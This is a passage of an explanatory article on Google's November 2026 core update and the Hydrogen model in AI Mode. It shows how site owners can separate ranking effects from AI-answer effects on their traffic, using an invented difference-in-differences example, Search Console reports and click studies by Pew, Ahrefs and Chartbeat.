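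Site owners' reports were mixed. On the forums that Schwartz quoted, one person had recovered from a 5% drop and then gained 10% over the weekend. Another had more visitors from Google but no sales, and a third called the whole period since September a disaster. When Schwartz asked for experiences on X, some people sent charts from well before the core update began. These comments come from a handful of people who chose to post. They can show that some sites gained and others lost, as happens in every core update, but they can't be used to estimate how many sites were affected or by how much.

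*The Panda-Style Update Happened*, a column by Taylor (2026), describes a more specific pattern in which templated folders and subdomains lost visibility. A templated folder is a part of a site whose pages all share one template, such as a page for every town with the same text and only the town's name changed. The title refers to Panda, a 2011 change to Google's ranking that demoted thin, low-quality pages.

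If Taylor is right, the update did more than Google implied by calling it "regular". But templated pages are also the easiest for an AI answer to replace, because they often hold one simple fact, such as a shop's opening hours. A drop in such a page's search position points to the core update, while a drop in clicks alone is more likely due to AI answers or ads.

### Choosing which weeks to compare

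Google advises site owners to wait at least a full week after a core update ends, then compare that week with one from before the update began. For the November update, site owners could compare the week from 25 November to 1 December with an earlier week, such as 3 to 9 November. Google advises against drastic action after a small drop, such as from position 2 to 4, but recommends a closer look at a large one, such as from 4 to 29.

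This advice works reasonably well when the core update is the only big change. In November, AI Mode used the old model in the week before the update and Hydrogen in the week after, so comparing the two weeks measures the combined effect of the update and the model change. The new ads also started around the last day of the earlier week.

The later week also includes Thanksgiving, Black Friday and Cyber Monday. A shop selling laptops should expect more searches then, and a site for accountants should expect fewer, whatever Google does. Southern also gives advice on reading holiday data in *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete* (2026). Comparing with Thanksgiving week in 2025 would remove most of the seasonal effect, but the comparison would then include the effects of a year of other core updates and two new default models.

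Waiting for an ordinary week may not help either, because on the day the November update ended, Google announced another for December, without giving a date. *Google Preannounces December 2026 Core Update* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that it is meant to improve how Google ranks content for "longer and more complex questions", along with personalized results for people who have turned these on. Google said Hydrogen also handles long, complicated questions better. If AI Mode's answers to them improve in January, it will be hard to tell whether the model or the ranking caused the improvement.

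Google had rarely announced an update in advance. Schwartz suspects it did so this time only because of new rules from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which require notice when UK users may see a significant shift in ranking. If so, the early notice is weak evidence of how large the December update will be.

### A worked comparison

Site owners can try to separate the effects by splitting their traffic into searches that show an AI answer and searches that don't. The core update can affect both groups, while a change in AI answers should mainly affect the first. The numbers below are invented.

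| Weekly clicks from Google | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches without an AI answer | 4,000 | 3,800 | −5% |
| Searches with an AI answer | 6,000 | 4,700 | −22% |
| All searches | 10,000 | 8,500 | −15% |

If the core update caused the 5% fall in clicks from searches without an AI answer, and had the same effect on searches with one, clicks from searches with an AI answer would have fallen from 6,000 to 5,700. They actually fell to 4,700, so the update would not explain the other 1,000 lost clicks, about 17% of the original 6,000. Economists call this method difference in differences.

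AI answers appeared in both weeks, so the 17 points measure how much more they hurt this site after the November changes, not their total effect. The difference includes the effects of Hydrogen, the new ads in AI Mode, and any increase in how completely an answer satisfies people.

The calculation assumes that the core update affected both groups equally, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Many searches without an AI answer are for a particular shop or website by name, and that site will appear near the top before and after almost any core update. AI answers are more common for questions such as "how do I clean a laptop fan", where dozens of pages compete and an update can change their rankings a lot.

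If the core update alone cut clicks from searches with AI answers by 15%, to 5,100, changes in the AI answers would account for a further loss of only 400 clicks, or about 7%. If the core update alone would instead have raised clicks to the site's how-to pages by 5%, to 6,300, changes in the AI answers would account for a loss of 1,600 clicks, or about 27%. The table is therefore consistent with effects of 7%, 17% and 27%, depending on an assumption about the core update that the site owner can't check directly.

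Searches can also move from one group to the other. If Google started showing AI answers for searches that had brought the site 200 clicks a week, clicks from searches without an AI answer would fall from 4,000 to 3,800 even if the core update had no effect. Any of the 200 clicks that remained would count toward the other group and make its fall look smaller. The owner can avoid this by sorting every search by whether it showed an AI answer in the first week and keeping it in that group.

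Two further checks would make the result more believable. The owner could look only at searches for which the site held the same position in both weeks, so that a lower ranking can't explain the missing clicks. The core update's effect on which pages the AI answer cites would remain. The owner could also compare the two groups over the weeks before November. If clicks from searches with AI answers were already falling by two percentage points more each week than clicks from the other group, about six of the 17 points would probably have appeared anyway.

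### What Search Console can separate

Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners, now has a report on generative AI features, which Google describes in its guide to optimising websites for AI search. Owners can see clicks and impressions (appearances of a link to the site) from AI answers, view them by page and compare two periods. A separate Insights report groups the searches for which the site appeared in AI Overviews and AI Mode.

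The most useful figure may be impression share, the percentage of AI answers on a topic that link to a site. If Google gave 1,000 AI answers about Lisbon hotels and 300 of them linked to a travel site, the site's share would be 30%. A fall to 20% would suggest that Google's systems were linking to other pages instead. If the share stayed at 30% while clicks fell, people were probably following the links less often or asking fewer questions about Lisbon hotels.

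However, these reports don't supply the numbers for the worked comparison. They cover a site's appearances in AI answers, but someone who sees an Overview may scroll past it and click an ordinary result. Subtracting AI clicks from total clicks therefore leaves clicks from both searches that showed an AI answer and searches that didn't. To tell them apart, an owner would need another source, such as a rank tracker, and the trackers were having trouble in November.

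Google's guide discusses AI Overviews and AI Mode together and doesn't say whether site owners can view them separately. This seriously limits any study of Hydrogen, because the model is the default in AI Mode but handles only the hardest questions in AI Overviews. The guide also doesn't mention a breakdown by model. A site owner can fairly conclude that clicks from AI answers fell after 12 November, but can't use Search Console to attribute the fall to Hydrogen.

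### Google and the publishers

Google argues that AI answers help people find more of the web. Like Stein, Rajan Patel promised links, writing on launch day of "even more links so you can discover sites from across the web", as quoted by Schwartz. In January, Stein had also justified the links by saying that AI answers can contain mistakes, so Google wants to be sure that "people can go and click in and see information themselves", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Integrates Core Search Signals Into AI Experiences* (2026).

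The changes Budaraju announced on 15 October were part of this effort. Links within the text of an answer now appear "higher up in responses more frequently", as Li (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links*. The "Dive Deeper" section at the end of some answers got small pictures and a design that Google considers more clickable. Google had already made links more direct in May.

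Better placement should help websites a little, since readers are more likely to notice a link beside the second sentence than one at the bottom. But a link only helps a website if it leads there. Southern explained in *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web* (2026) that Google's AI Overviews contain several kinds of links, some of which don't reach the web.

Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of Search, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks from Search to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year. She added that the average click had become more valuable, because fewer people returned to Google straight away. Google didn't publish the figures behind either statement.

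Publishers mainly object that an answer made from their work removes the reason to visit their sites. A newspaper earns money when readers see its ads or subscribe, so it earns nothing from a link that nobody clicks. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025. It argued that it had no real choice about supplying content for them, because blocking Google would also have ended the traffic it still got from ordinary search results.

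Site owners now have more choice over whether Google shows their sites in generative AI features. According to Google's guide, a site must be included through a setting in Search Console before it can appear there. Opting out may not bring readers back, because Google can still answer the question from other sites' pages, without a link to the publisher that opted out. A single newspaper therefore gains little by opting out unless most of its competitors do too.

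Google and publishers are partly arguing about different quantities. Suppose 1,000 searches used to produce 600 clicks to 50 websites and now produce 400 clicks to 80. Google would be right that people are reaching a wider range of sites, and publishers would be right that total visits have fallen by a third, though the small sites that Google has added might welcome the change.

### How often people click

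The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, published the best-known measurement in July 2025. Pew examined the 68,879 Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had agreed to share their web browsing. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary.

People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. Websites therefore got roughly 90 visits per 1,000 searches with a summary and about 150 per 1,000 searches without one. People stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

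Pew tracked what people did instead of asking them, which is a great strength because few people remember what they clicked. But Google didn't choose at random which searches got a summary. Summaries were much more common for long searches and for questions. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not click anything even if Google shows only links. Part of the gap between 8% and 15% could therefore come from the kind of search, much as a core update can affect two groups of searches differently. Google criticised the study on similar grounds, calling its set of searches unrepresentative.

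A February 2026 study by Ahrefs, a search-marketing software company, partly addressed this problem. It compared click-through rates in December 2023, before Google introduced AI Overviews, and December 2025 for 300,000 search terms, half with Overviews and half informational terms without them. After adjusting for the general decline in clicks, the study found that an Overview was associated with a 58% lower click-through rate for the top-ranked page. Ahrefs' April 2025 study had found a 34.5% reduction.

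This design resembles the worked comparison but improves on it in an important way, because Ahrefs looked at whichever page was in first place. A core update that moved a different page to the top wouldn't by itself produce the result. The terms with Overviews could still have changed in other ways over those two years, for example if Google put more ads or videos above the links. Ahrefs also sells tools to people who worry about their rankings. Still, Pew found an effect in the same direction using a very different kind of data, and differences between searches seem unlikely to explain all of a gap that size.

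Publishers' total traffic from Google Search has also fallen. In January 2026 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, published figures from the analytics company Chartbeat for more than 2,500 news sites. They showed a drop of about a third worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, and of 38% in the United States. The figures don't separate the effect of AI answers from the effects of core updates, differences in the news between the two years and readers moving to chatbots. They also don't directly contradict Reid's claim that clicks were stable, because her claim covered all websites, and clicks to forums, shops or video sites could have grown while clicks to news sites fell.

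All of these measurements predate Hydrogen, and those by Pew and Ahrefs concern summaries above a list of ordinary results. Pew saw a click on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with a summary. AI Mode has no such list, so websites can only get visitors from the links in its answers. If people clicked those links as rarely as they clicked links in summaries in 2025, 1,000 AI Mode answers would send websites about 10 visitors. The real number is probably higher, because someone comparing laptops in AI Mode may well want to open a review or a shop, and Google has since made the links easier to see. Even at five times that rate, websites would get about 50 visitors from 1,000 answers, a third of what Pew found for searches without a summary.
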